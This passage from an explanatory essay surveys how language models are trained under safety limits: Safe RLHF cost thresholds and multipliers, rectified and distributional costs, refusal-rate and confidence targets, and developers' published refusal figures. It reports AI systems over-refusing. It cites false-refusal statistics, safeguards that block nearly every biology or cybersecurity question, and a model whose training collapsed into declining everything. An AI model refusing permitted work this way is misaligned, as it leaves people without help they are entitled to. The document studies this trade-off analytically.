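C₁ is the cost of the more harmful answer and C₂ the cost of the other. Each answer's s is +1 if the workers marked it unsafe and −1 if they marked it safe. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns a score into a probability. The first term comes from the ranking. The other two are small when unsafe answers have positive costs and safe answers have negative ones.

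Dai and colleagues interpret the label terms as comparisons with an imaginary borderline answer whose cost is zero. A cost of 2 means an 88% chance that a person would find the answer more harmful than the borderline one, and a cost of −3 means a 5% chance. The rankings still matter, since training reduced harm much less when the researchers used the score of a plain safe-or-unsafe classifier as the cost.

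### Updating the model and the multiplier

Dai and colleagues first state their goal as a limit on every answer: no answer to any prompt may cost more than zero. They considered this too hard to guarantee with reinforcement learning, so they limited the average cost instead. (They write the threshold as −d. The notation here follows *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025), which restates the problem and then proposes a fixed penalty for it.)

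Training alternates between the model and the multiplier. The model answers a batch of prompts, the reward and cost models score the answers, and PPO adjusts the language model to increase

(reward − λ·cost)/(1 + λ).

Dividing by 1 + λ stops the updates from growing with the multiplier. At λ = 4, for example, the cost gets 80% of the weight and the reward 20%. The algorithm then updates the multiplier:

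ln λ ← ln λ + α·λ·(average cost − d).

This is the usual multiplier update applied to the logarithm of λ, which keeps λ above zero but makes it grow slowly when it is small. Suppose the step size α is 0.04 and the average cost is 5 above the threshold. In one step, λ grows by about 10% if it starts at 0.5, but by only 1% if it starts at 0.05. A model that has stayed well within the threshold for a long time will have a small λ, so it could start exceeding the threshold with little penalty at first.

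The average cost in this update is a moving average over recent batches. Costs vary widely from one answer to the next, so the average of a single batch is noisy, and the multiplier would respond to that noise. A moving average reduces the noise but is slower to reflect a real change in costs.

Safe RLHF sets a target only for harm. The KL penalty has a fixed weight of 0.1, and a term for ordinary text prediction has a fixed weight in each round.

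### Three rounds of training

Dai and colleagues started with Alpaca-7B, a small chatbot that gave harmful answers to about half of their test prompts. They applied the method three times, producing Beaver-v1, v2 and v3. In each round they collected new answers and labels and trained new reward and cost models. From the second round on, they also searched for prompts that made the latest model give harmful answers and added those prompts to the training set.

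| | Beaver-v1 | Beaver-v2 | Beaver-v3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold on average cost | 0 | −3 | −3 |
| Starting multiplier | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Multiplier step size | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Cost model's accuracy in separating safe from unsafe | 95.6% | 84.5% | 85.9% |

The share of answers that workers judged harmful fell from 53.08% for Alpaca-7B to 2.45% for Beaver-v3. People also rated Beaver-v3 364 Elo points higher for helpfulness, which on the usual scale means winning about 89% of comparisons with Alpaca-7B.

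The threshold accounts for only part of this improvement, since the prompts, labels and cost models changed as well. The two thresholds of −3 may not represent the same level of harm, because they apply to different cost models. The labels fix only the zero point of each model's cost scale, and the later cost models placed that point less accurately.

A separate experiment compared Safe RLHF with training on reward − ν·cost, using seven fixed weights ν from 0.01 to 100. GPT-4 compared each model's answers with Alpaca-7B's. Weights of 0.5 and below favored helpfulness at the expense of harmlessness, and weights of 5 and above did the opposite. Weights of 1 and 2 gave more balanced results, but Dai and colleagues found that these models still improved less than with Safe RLHF.

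This is surprising because, with a KL penalty, the right fixed weight in theory gives the same policy as a target. Perhaps none of the seven weights was close enough to the right one. Or a changing multiplier may help because training stops before reaching the best policy, so the result depends on the path training took. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations.

### Safe answers can offset harmful ones

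Suppose a model gives 100 answers, of which 90 have a cost of −1 and 10 have a cost of +9. The average is zero, so the model meets a threshold of zero even though one answer in ten is harmful. A lower threshold doesn't rule this out. With a threshold of −3, the model can still give the same ten harmful answers if the other 90 have an average cost of about −4.3.

Under a limit on the average cost, reducing an answer's cost from −1 to −2 helps meet the limit as much as reducing it from 9 to 8, but the first change may not benefit users. The cost model's score expresses a probability, so a very low cost largely reflects the model's confidence that an answer is safe. Greater confidence that one answer is safe can therefore offset harm in another.

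*Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2024) calls this "safety compensation". One experiment began with a model whose average cost was already below zero, although nearly half its answers were unsafe. Further training with a limit on the average cost did not make the model safer, because it already met the limit.

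Liu, Zheng and Sun (2024) report a similar case in *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization*. They combined DPO with a threshold of zero on average cost, and the model they considered best had an average cost of −0.58. The costs of individual answers varied so much that nearly half would be above zero if they followed a bell curve.

On the same prompts, Beaver-v1 averaged −11.64, far below the threshold of zero used in its training. The test prompts may have been easier than the training prompts, but the comparison suggests that Beaver-v1 was mostly safe because training took it well below the threshold, and that just meeting the threshold would have allowed many more harmful answers.

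### Limits on each answer

Peng and colleagues return to the stricter goal that no answer may have a cost above zero. Their method, rectified policy optimisation, replaces each cost C with max(C, 0), so safe answers count as zero however low their cost. In the example with 100 answers, the average rectified cost is 0.9, and it can reach zero only if no answer is harmful.

Rectifying the cost removes the offsetting but makes the mathematics harder. A rectified cost is never negative, so no policy can be strictly below the limit, and the usual guarantees for multipliers no longer apply. As in the earlier example of minimising x subject to x² ≤ 0, increasing the weight may bring the cost closer to the limit without ever reaching it. With a KL penalty, any answer that the reference model might give keeps some probability, so no finite weight eliminates harmful answers completely.

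The weight in this method therefore only goes up:

λ ← min(λ + α·average of max(C, 0), λ_max).

The cap λ_max keeps the weight λ from growing without bound. Once λ reaches the cap, it acts as a fixed penalty weight on harm above zero. Peng and colleagues prove that the uncapped problem is equivalent to the strict limit, but the proof doesn't guarantee that a trained model will meet that limit. The model trains only for helpfulness on safe answers, and for a mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness that depends on λ on unsafe ones.

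They compared the method with Safe RLHF on two small models:

| Model and training | Average cost | Safe answers, by cost model | Safe answers, by GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B, before | 6.24 | 44.0% | 23.7% |
| Alpaca-7B, Safe RLHF | −12.50 | 90.6% | 51.2% |
| Alpaca-7B, rectified | −13.85 | 96.1% | 72.0% |
| Llama 3.2-3B, before | 7.51 | 41.6% | 22.0% |
| Llama 3.2-3B, Safe RLHF | −6.92 | 76.7% | 45.9% |
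| Llama 3.2-3B, rectified | −12.43 | 91.5% | 68.6% |

GPT-4 judged mostly different prompts, so the last two columns aren't directly comparable. The rectified models also scored slightly higher on reward than the starting models, while the Safe RLHF models scored lower.

The Alpaca results are better evidence about offsetting than the Llama results. The two trained Alpaca models have similar average costs, but 9.4% of answers are unsafe when training limits the average cost, compared with 3.9% when it uses rectified costs. One weakness is that Peng and colleagues used a released Safe RLHF model for this comparison instead of training their own. With Llama, the rectified model also has a much lower average cost, so a stricter threshold for Safe RLHF might have closed part of the gap.

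Meta had already used a threshold on individual answers in a released family of chatbots. *Llama 2* (2023) describes training with two reward models, one for helpfulness and one for safety. During PPO, an answer's reward was its safety score if the prompt was tagged as likely to produce unsafe answers or if the safety score was below 0.15. Otherwise the reward was the helpfulness score. On untagged prompts, increasing a safety score already above 0.15 did not change the reward, much as a rectified cost sets all negative values to zero.

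Meta chose a cut-off of 0.15 for filtering out unsafe answers. It reported that, on its own safety test set, 89% of the answers scoring below 0.15 were unsafe, but only 55% of all unsafe answers scored that low. A higher cut-off would have caught more of them, probably with more false alarms. The missed answers mattered less than the 55% suggests because the safety score always applied to tagged prompts. Unlike the cost threshold in Safe RLHF, Llama 2's threshold has no multiplier that adjusts to meet it. For untagged prompts, each answer's safety score determines which reward model applies.

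### High-confidence limits

Safe RLHF estimates average cost from a sample of answers, so a model may appear to meet its threshold by luck. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, limit the probability of this mistake. Their method, HC-RLHF, works as follows:

1. Divide the prompts into a training set and a safety-test set.
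2. Train the model so that its average cost plus a safety margin stays below the threshold. The margin grows with the standard deviation of the costs.
3. Run the finished model on the safety-test prompts and calculate an upper confidence bound on its true average cost.
4. Release the model if the bound is at or below the threshold. Otherwise return "No Solution Found".

If the developer accepts an error probability of 10%, the method returns a model that breaks the threshold at most 10% of the time. The guarantee assumes that averages over many answers are roughly normally distributed and that users' prompts resemble the test prompts. The second assumption may fail if people learn to rephrase harmful requests.

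The guarantee still applies only to the average cost. Suppose that 90% of a model's answers have a cost of −1.2 and 10% have a cost of +9. In a test on 1,000 answers with those proportions, the average cost is −0.18 and its upper bound is about −0.06. The model passes with a threshold of zero, although 10% of its answers are harmful.

A cost of zero is also a less reliable boundary between safe and unsafe answers than in Safe RLHF. Chittepu and colleagues train their cost model on comparisons alone, leaving out the label terms because they think these artificially push costs up or down. By Latham and Moharrami's argument, nothing then ties zero to that boundary. The method can give 90% confidence that the average cost is below zero, but it doesn't establish how harmful an answer with a cost of zero is.

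In 30 training runs with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, HC-RLHF never returned a model that exceeded the cost threshold. If the true failure rate were 10%, 30 runs without a failure would happen only about 4% of the time, so the result supports the guarantee. But every model also passed the safety test, apparently because the safety margin used during training was large enough. The experiment therefore didn't show whether the test would reject an unsafe model.

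The researchers also tried five thresholds from 0 to −12 with a three-billion-parameter model. HC-RLHF met all five, while Safe RLHF missed −9 and −12. They ran each combination only once. On 100 prompts, GPT-4 rated HC-RLHF's answer less harmful than Safe RLHF's for 46 and more harmful for 29.

### Limits on the whole distribution of costs

*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) compares the full distribution of the trained model's costs with the reference model's. If each model's answers are sorted from least to most costly and matched by rank, the trained model dominates the reference when its cost is no higher at any rank. Its worst answers must then be at least as safe as the reference's worst answers, and improvements elsewhere can't make up for a failure there.

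Full dominance is difficult to optimise. Their method, RAD, instead adds up the improvements at the ranks where the trained model is better and requires the total to reach a level κ:

∫ w(q)·max(0, Q_ref(q) − Q_new(q)) dq ≥ κ.

Q(q) is the cost at rank q, where q runs from 0 for the safest answer to 1 for the most harmful. The weight w(q) sets how much each rank counts. A multiplier enforces the cost threshold as it would any other target.

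The requirement counts improvements but ignores ranks where the trained model is worse. Suppose 90% of the reference model's answers cost 0 and 10% cost 5, while 90% of the trained model's answers cost −12 and 10% cost 9. With equal weights, the improvement is 0.9 × 12 = 10.8, which meets a κ of 10 even though the worst tenth of answers has become more harmful. Chittepu and colleagues' guarantee that risk falls by at least κ therefore assumes that no rank gets worse. They report that such worsening typically shrinks to nearly zero by the end of training.

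A developer can also address the problem by choosing w. Putting all the weight on the worst tenth of answers limits their average cost, which is called conditional value at risk (CVaR). In the example, the improvement would then be zero and the model would fail. A less extreme w increases the weight smoothly towards the most harmful answers.

The researchers trained a three-billion-parameter model with κ set to 10 and compared it with Safe RLHF at a threshold of −10. The two requirements were comparable because the reference model's average cost was about zero. They also tested the models on HarmBench, a set of adversarial prompts, and used GPT-4o-mini to choose the less harmful answer.

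| Training | Safe answers, by cost model | HarmBench wins against Safe RLHF | HarmBench losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | 93% | – | – |
| RAD, equal weights | 92% | 38% | 40% |
| RAD, weight near a single rank | 88% | 40% | 32% |
| RAD, exponentially rising weights | 96% | 28% | 20% |
| RAD, worst answers only (CVaR) | 97% | 29% | 25% |

With equal weights, RAD did about as well as Safe RLHF. This makes sense because, if no rank gets worse, a limit with equal weights is a limit on the average. RAD's advantage apparently comes from giving more weight to the most harmful answers, and comparing whole distributions adds little by itself. RAD matched Safe RLHF on helpfulness with exponentially rising weights but was somewhat less helpful with CVaR. RAD's gains are modest, and the HarmBench results varied by several percentage points between the three runs of each version.

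RAD depends less on the zero point than HC-RLHF does. Adding the same number to every cost changes the scores of the trained model and the reference model equally, so the improvement stays the same. But RAD's target is relative, so a model could be much safer than a very harmful reference model and still be too harmful to release.

### Thresholds applied when the model is in use

All these methods require new training whenever the threshold changes. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) introduces LARA, which leaves the language model unchanged and applies the threshold while the model is answering users. LARA works most directly with best-of-n sampling, where it selects the answer with the highest reward − λ·cost.

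The developer has to find λ beforehand. As in Huang and colleagues' method for safety margins, the developer samples and scores answers to a small set of prompts, but no training follows. Weighting each sampled answer by exp((reward − λ·cost)/β) gives an estimate of the best policy's average cost at any λ. As λ rises, this average cost falls at a rate equal to the variance of the cost, averaged over prompts, divided by β. Because the average cost never increases with λ, the developer can find the right λ by repeatedly halving the range of possible values.

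Chittepu and colleagues prove that the estimated λ approaches the correct value as the numbers of prompts and sampled answers grow. As in Safe RLHF, the threshold applies to the average, so harmless answers can still offset harmful ones. The calibration assumes that real prompts resemble the calibration prompts. The researchers describe λ as a heuristic for systems that steer the model token by token, because it is calculated for complete answers.

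In best-of-n tests on two 3-billion-parameter models, weights below the calibrated one (0.6 for the Llama model) failed to meet the threshold, while larger weights met it but reduced helpfulness more than necessary. LARA balanced helpfulness and harmlessness better than the other methods that need no training, but Safe RLHF, which does require training, did better than LARA. LARA therefore suits developers who need different thresholds for different products or can't retrain the model.

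A second evaluation raises doubts about what the threshold achieved. When GPT-4o-mini rated the answers, best-of-n scored about the same whether the penalty weight on harm was zero, the calibrated value or much larger. Chittepu and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o-mini mixes helpfulness and harmlessness into a general impression of quality. Its ratings of the two qualities had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the reward and cost models used in the evaluation. Alternatively, the cost models may detect differences that matter little to an outside judge, in which case LARA could meet its threshold exactly without making the answers noticeably safer.

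## Refusal rates as targets

Under a limit on average cost, safe answers can offset harmful ones because the cost model gives safe answers negative scores. A developer can avoid this by counting each harmful answer as 1 and every other answer as 0. The average is then the share of answers that are harmful, and no answer can cancel out another. But a mildly harmful answer counts as much as a dangerous one.

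Developers can count refusals in the same way, but they have to decide which requests to include:

- The overall refusal rate is the share of all requests that a model declines.
- The false refusal rate is the share of harmless requests that it declines.
- The violation rate is the share of harmful requests that it answers in a way the developer's rules forbid.

### Why the overall rate is a poor target

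Suppose a developer trains a model to decline exactly 5% of requests. For simplicity, assume that any harmful request the model doesn't decline gets a harmful answer. The best the model can do then depends on how many requests are harmful:

| | 2% of requests harmful | 20% of requests harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests declined | at most 2 points | at most 5 points |
| Harmless requests declined | at least 3 points | possibly none |
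| Harmful requests answered | possibly none | at least 15 points |
| Lowest possible false refusal rate | 3.1% | 0% |
| Lowest possible violation rate | 0% | 75% |

Suppose a model is trained to refuse exactly 5% of requests. If 2% of requests are harmful, the model has to refuse some harmless ones to reach the target, even after refusing every harmful one. If 20% are harmful, it can refuse at most a quarter of them. Making 5% an upper limit would fix the first problem, because the model could stop at 2%, but not the second.

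If h is the harmful share, v the violation rate and f the false refusal rate, then

overall refusal rate = h·(1 − v) + (1 − h)·f.

Very different models can therefore have the same overall rate. *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) reports results for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open model, on 11,000 prompts. The model refused 32.0% of them, but this overall rate doesn't show whether it was too strict or too lax. It refused only 1.2% of the harmless prompts and let through 37.3% of the harmful ones. The formula implies that about half of the prompts were harmful. If the model's refusal rates for harmful and harmless prompts stayed the same, it would refuse about 13.5% of requests if 20% were harmful, and 2.4% if 2% were.

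The false refusal rate and the violation rate depend on which harmless and harmful requests a test contains, but not on the proportion of harmful ones. For example, a model is more likely to needlessly refuse a question about mixing cleaning products than one about soup.

Refusal rates also depend on what counts as a refusal. The raters in the Llama study distinguished four types of refusal and five types of compliance, and "correction" appears in both lists. A model can also respond safely without refusing, for example by explaining why something is dangerous and leaving out the instructions, so the violation rate can be lower than the share of harmful requests that the model doesn't refuse.

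### Limiting one error and minimising the other

*Imbalanced classification* (2020) describes Neyman–Pearson classification, a standard statistical method for cases where one of two kinds of error is more serious. The method limits the rate of the more serious error to a stated level and minimises the other. For refusals, a developer could require a violation rate of at most 5% and then train the model to decline as few harmless requests as possible.

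*Intentional Control of Type I Error over Unconscious Data Distortion* (2018) gives an example that also applies to refusals. Suppose a filter scores each request for how harmless it looks and lets the model answer if the score is above a cut-off. Scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 0 for harmful requests and 2 for harmless ones. One option is to choose the cut-off that makes the fewest mistakes, which gives every mistake a weight of 1. The other is to choose a cut-off that limits the violation rate.

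| Rule | Cut-off | Violation rate | False refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewest mistakes, half of requests harmful | 1.00 | 16% | 16% |
| Fewest mistakes, a third harmful | 0.65 | 26% | 9% |
| Fewest mistakes, 2% harmful | −0.95 | 83% | 0.2% |
| Violation rate at most 5%, any mix | 1.65 | 5% | 36% |

As harmful requests become rarer, letting them through adds less to the total number of mistakes, so the fixed weight produces a laxer filter. The target keeps the cut-off in the same place. It also exposes a trade-off, since this filter can reach a 5% violation rate only by refusing more than a third of harmless requests. The filter therefore can't also keep refusals of harmless requests to 5%, and a multiplier used to enforce both limits would keep growing. To meet both, the filter would have to separate harmful requests from harmless ones more accurately.

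A developer has to estimate these rates from a sample. If a cut-off lets through exactly 5% of the harmful requests in a test, it will let through more than 5% of all harmful requests about half the time. *Neyman-Pearson (NP) classification algorithms and NP receiver operating characteristics (NP-ROC)* (2016) therefore sets the cut-off using harmful examples held out from training, with a margin for sampling error. With 59 such examples, a developer who wants 95% confidence in a 5% limit has to set the cut-off at the highest score among them. The true violation rate is then too high only if none of the 59 came from the top-scoring 5% of harmful requests, which has a probability of 0.95⁵⁹, or 4.8%. With more examples, the cut-off can be less strict. Like the safety test in HC-RLHF, this works only if future harmful requests resemble the examples.

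### Training to a rate

A filter has a single cut-off to move, but a language model's refusals depend on all its parameters, so training has to enforce any limit on how often it refuses. Cotter, Jiang and colleagues study this problem for classifiers, which sort examples into categories, in *Optimization with Non-Differentiable Constraints* (2018). What they call a rate constraint limits how often a classifier makes a certain decision on a chosen set of examples. For instance, a developer might require a classifier to recognise at least 80% of the positive cases in India.

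They prefer constraints to penalties because a constraint has an absolute meaning. The 80% requirement means the same thing whether it is used alone or with a hundred similar requirements for other countries. Penalty weights can affect one another in unexpected ways, particularly when the goals apply to different datasets. This is true of refusal goals, because a developer measures false refusals on harmless requests and violations on harmful ones.

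The difficulty is that a rate is a count. A tiny change in a classifier's parameters usually changes no decisions at all, so the slope of the rate is zero almost everywhere and gives training no direction. The usual remedy is to replace the count with a smooth stand-in, which can be wrong in either direction. Suppose a model refuses whenever a score s is above zero, and the limit on false refusals is 5%:

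- The hinge stand-in, max(0, 1 + s), is 0.5 for a request with a score of −0.5. If all harmless requests have that score, the stand-in reports 50%, although the model refuses none of them.
- The sigmoid stand-in, 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), is about 0.5 for a score just above zero. If 10% of harmless requests have such scores and the rest score far below zero, the stand-in reports 5%, although the model refuses 10%.

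Cotter and colleagues use the smooth stand-in only to train the model's parameters, which requires a slope, and adjust the multiplier using the actual count. In the hinge example, the real rate is below its limit, so the multiplier would fall and the mistaken 50% would stop affecting training. Their guarantees apply to a random mixture of models, with at most one more model than there are constraints. They also tested versions that produce a single model, which has no guarantee.

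Smooth measures are easier to build for language models because these models give every possible answer a probability. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) adds up the probabilities of a list of refusal phrases, such as "I cannot" and "It is not appropriate". The sum is approximate because some phrases on the list begin with others and are counted twice. The Llama study used only the probability of "I can't", which covered about 88% of that model's refusals. As a training target, such a measure would miss refusals worded differently.

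Reinforcement learning can use the false refusal rate itself instead of a stand-in. As in Safe RLHF, a developer can sample answers and give each one a cost, in this case 1 for a false refusal and 0 for anything else. The expected cost is the false refusal rate, which changes smoothly with the model's probabilities.

### A fixed share of questions answered

Models can also decline questions because they are likely to get them wrong. Researchers call the share of questions a model answers its coverage. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2019), in *SelectiveNet*, trained image classifiers to a stated coverage c by minimising

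error on answered questions + 32 · max(0, c − coverage)².

This penalty has a target, but its weight stays fixed at 32. The penalty is zero once coverage reaches the target and otherwise grows with the shortfall, much as the proportional heater's output rises the colder the room is.

On new images from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, coverage was above target in some cases and below it in others. Networks trained for 70%, 85% and 95% coverage answered on 77.3%, 85.3% and 91.0% of the images. A proportional correction can explain only a shortfall, so the main cause was probably that the networks behaved differently on images they had not seen in training. Geifman and El-Yaniv attribute this to the networks' large capacity.

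After training, the researchers adjusted the network's coverage, the share of images it answers, to match the target. The network gives each image a score for whether to answer, so they ran it on a separate set of images and moved the cut-off until the right share passed. These images don't need labels. With 5,000 of them, coverage will be within 1.9 percentage points of the target with 95% confidence.

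Training to a target still helped the networks choose which images to skip, although adjusting the cut-off after training controlled how many they skipped. At 70% coverage, the error on answered images was 0.32%, compared with 0.42% for an ordinary network that skipped the images it was least confident about.

A coverage target has the same weakness as a target for the overall refusal rate. A model that has to answer 75% of questions must decline a quarter of the questions on an easy test and guess at many of those on a hard one.

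### A target that sets its own penalty

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, propose a target for confidence instead. They argue that language models make up answers partly because most tests reward guessing. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know", so even a guess with a small chance of being right scores better on average than admitting uncertainty.

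Their remedy is to state a confidence target t in the question itself and score the answer accordingly. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. If the model's chance of being right is q, the expected score for answering is

q − (1 − q)·t/(1 − t) = (q − t)/(1 − t).

The denominator is positive, so answering has a higher expected score than "I don't know" only when q is greater than t. With t = 0.75, for example, a wrong answer loses 3 points. Answering then has an expected score of 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points at 80% confidence and −0.2 points at 70%. Kalai and colleagues print a penalty of 2 for this target, but their formula gives 3. The penalty is 1 for a target of 0.5 and 9 for a target of 0.9.

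Here the target determines the penalty weight. Once the developer sets the values of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions, the weight can be calculated directly, without a search algorithm.

The target applies to each answer, which makes it stricter than the same target for average accuracy. Suppose a model is certain of half the questions and has an even chance of getting each of the others right. If it answers everything, its average accuracy is 75%, which meets a 75% average target because the certain answers offset the guesses. With a confidence target of 0.75, the model should decline all the questions it would be guessing on. The share it declines depends on how difficult the questions are, so it would decline none on an easy test.

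### Teaching a model to follow the target

Stating the penalty in the prompt seems to have little effect by itself. In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) told 11 models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, that they would lose between 1 and 100 points for a wrong answer. With a penalty of 100, answering improves a model's expected score only if it is more than 99% confident. The models still typically declined to answer fewer than 1% of questions and got more than 10% wrong.

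Mohamadi and colleagues then trained separate models with different fixed penalties. A penalty of λ implies a confidence target of λ/(1 + λ), which is the same formula in reverse. On hard problems from MATH, a set of competition questions, they trained a four-billion-parameter model with these results:

| Penalty for a wrong answer | Implied confidence target | Wrong answers, share of all questions | Accuracy when answering |
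|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 11.4% | 88.6% |
| 1 | 50% | 6.25% | 93% |
| 10 | 91% | 2.75% | 95.8% |

With a penalty of 10, the model declined 34% of the questions. Even a penalty of 1 cut wrong answers nearly in half while the model still got 87.6% of all questions right.

High penalties for wrong answers can stop a model from learning. On logic puzzles, a smaller model with a penalty of 10 declined 97% of the easy puzzles around step 80 of training, then recovered to 10% by step 300. With a penalty of 20, it ended up declining everything. Early in training, few answers are reliable enough to justify risking such a penalty, so the model scores better by abstaining. Once it always abstains, it has nothing left to learn from, as when entropy collapses.

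Training a separate model for each target is expensive, and Kalai and colleagues had suggested that one model could serve all of them. Wu, Liu and colleagues tried this with a four-billion-parameter model in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025). They drew a random target for each training question, included it in the prompt and applied the matching penalty. The trained model declined about equally often at every target, and too often even when the target was zero. In a similar experiment by Mohamadi and colleagues, a single model declined more at higher penalties, but its rate varied by only 8 points, compared with 34 for the separately trained models.

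Wu and colleagues therefore trained the model to state its confidence p with each answer, and used a rule outside the model to withhold answers with p below the target t. Averaged over all targets, the penalised reward is 2p − p² for a right answer and −p² for a wrong one. If the model's true chance of being right is q, its expected reward is 2pq − p². This is highest when p equals q, so the model does best by stating q. Users can choose the target after training.

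He, He and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, explain why the single model ignored its target. Wu and colleagues had used GRPO, and the trouble lay in its division by the group's standard deviation. Take a group of eight answers, four right and four wrong:

| Target | Rewards | Advantages in GRPO | Advantages without the division |
|---|---|---|---|
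| 0.5 | 1 and −1 | 1 and −1 | 1 and −1 |
| 0.9 | 1 and −9 | 1 and −1 | 5 and −5 |

GRPO turns both sets of rewards into the same advantages, so the larger penalty has no effect. The same happens in any group with only two kinds of outcome. The size of the penalty affects the advantages only in groups that contain right answers, wrong answers and abstentions, and such groups were rare.

He and colleagues removed the division, but questions with high targets could then dominate training and make it unstable, because a wrong answer at a target of 0.99 loses 99 points. They therefore multiplied all the rewards for a target t by (1 − t)ᵇ. This scales the expected score without changing its sign, so answering is still better than refusing in the same cases. With b fixed at 0, the refusal rate swung sharply during training. The model again failed to distinguish between targets when b was fixed at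 1, but raising b steadily from 0 to 1 worked.

They tested a four-billion-parameter model on eight benchmarks covering mathematics, science and general knowledge. As the target rose from 0.1 to 0.9, the share of questions the model declined rose from about 19% to 49%, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%. When it had to answer everything, it was nearly as accurate as a model trained without penalties. This shows that one model can learn to follow a stated target, although its accuracy of 81% was well short of the 90% target.

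The shortfall varied widely between datasets. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, accuracy never fell below the target. On SimpleQA-Verified, which asks for obscure facts, the model could answer about 5% of the questions, and its accuracy averaged 38 points below targets that averaged 45%. A larger model, with 30 billion parameters, still fell short by 37 points. Pooling all the questions hides this failure, because the larger model's average shortfall is then only 0.1 points.

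The formula t/(1 − t) gives the right penalty only if the model can judge its own chance of being right. Nothing in the training measures accuracy and raises the penalty when accuracy is too low. A multiplier could do that, but on SimpleQA-Verified the penalty might have to rise until the model declines almost every question.

Having a model state its confidence and then applying an outside rule remains a serious alternative. He and colleagues compared their method with RLCR, which trains models to report confidence. They used a score that rewards right answers and penalises wrong ones according to the target. Pooled over all questions, RLCR scored higher with the smaller model and lower with the larger one. RLCR's stated confidences came only in steps of 0.1, whereas the model given its target in the prompt responded to changes of 0.01.

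### What developers publish

No leading developer appears to disclose a target refusal rate for training its models. Developers report refusals as a measurement of the finished model. The closest published work on language models is research on confidence targets, including two studies from the Chinese company ByteDance. In this research, the refusal rate depends on the questions rather than being set in advance.

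The main safety measure in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is the share of responses that OpenAI's rules allow, whether or not the model refuses. The test conversations resemble difficult cases from real use and focus on requests that earlier models handled badly, so OpenAI warns that the error rates don't represent ordinary traffic. OpenAI measures needless refusals separately and plots them against safety. Astra scored better on safety than GPT-5.6 and GPT-5.5 and refused needlessly less often. OpenAI also trained Astra so that it can apply a stricter refusal boundary to users flagged as high risk. This makes the level of caution adjustable, but OpenAI describes it by the range of requests it covers rather than by a refusal rate.

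Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 covers one model with two levels of safeguards. On Anthropic's standard safety tests, Mythos 5.1 rarely refused harmless requests on sensitive topics, but gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models. An overall refusal rate could have hidden that change. For Fable 5.1, separate classifiers also block some requests about cybersecurity. Anthropic chose a wider safety margin for these classifiers because the model is more capable, accepting that they will block some harmless uses in order to miss fewer harmful ones, but it describes the margin in words rather than as a number.

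The clearest published figures concern the previous version, Claude Fable 5, and they show how much the mix of requests matters. Its safeguards pass some questions to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. At launch, Anthropic said that they triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average and would sometimes catch harmless requests. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports what happened when outsiders ran their own tests:

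| Where the safeguards were measured | How often they stepped in |
|---|---|
| All users' sessions | less than 5% |
| Agents' Last Exam, a set of long practical tasks | about 35% of tasks |
| Vals AI's questions on biology and cybersecurity | nearly 100% |

The figure of less than 5% is an overall rate, so it doesn't show how many of the blocked sessions were harmless. It also isn't comparable with the "very low rates of over-refusal" that Anthropic reports in Fable 5's system card, which are for harmless prompts related to its usage policy, user wellbeing and bias. Both statements could be true even if a biologist found the model almost unusable for work questions.

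Developers may use numerical refusal targets internally without publishing them. The published results can't show whether they do, because a model trained with fixed penalty weights and one trained to a target could have the same measured refusal rates.

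## What a target rewards and what it leaves unrewarded

Even when a fixed penalty weight and a target lead to the same model, their effects differ if, for example, harmful answers start to earn more reward or become easier to avoid.

### Pressure at the limit

Suppose a penalty weight of 20 and a harm limit of 10 both lead to an average harm of 10. Under the limit, the multiplier has settled at 20, so for now both methods train the model to increase reward minus 20 times harm. If average harm falls to 9 with reward unchanged, this score rises by 20 in either case.

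The two methods differ once harm has fallen to 9. The fixed weight stays at 20, so a further fall to 8 is worth another 20 points. With a limit of 10, harm of 9 leaves slack, so the multiplier starts to fall. If harmful answers still earn extra reward, harm then drifts back up to 10. If they don't, the multiplier falls to zero and harm settles at whatever level the reward alone produces.

In an experiment by Latham and Moharrami, a policy settled almost exactly at its target. The policy chose between two candidate answers to each prompt. Its main objective was safety and its target was for helpfulness, the reverse of the usual arrangement. The average helpfulness score had to be at least −0.6473, and it rose from −0.8867 to −0.6479. It presumably stopped there because more helpfulness would have reduced safety.

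*Certifiable Safe RLHF* combines the two forms. It subtracts a fixed weight times max(0, average cost − d), where d is the threshold, so the penalty disappears once the average cost falls to d. Suppose the threshold is 10, the weight is 25, and lowering the average cost from 11 to 10 reduces reward by 20 points. The model then stops at 10. If the same change reduced reward by 30 points, the model would score higher by staying above the threshold. The penalty therefore doesn't reward going below the threshold, and it prevents the model from exceeding the threshold only if the weight is large enough.

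### Two thought experiments

Suppose a model trained without any limit has a harm of 30, and bringing harm down to h lowers usefulness by k·(30 − h)²/2 points. At first k is 1, so removing one more unit of harm lowers usefulness by 30 − h points, as in the earlier example based on Weitzman's analysis. A weight of 20 and a limit of 10 both bring harm down to 10, lowering usefulness by 200 points.

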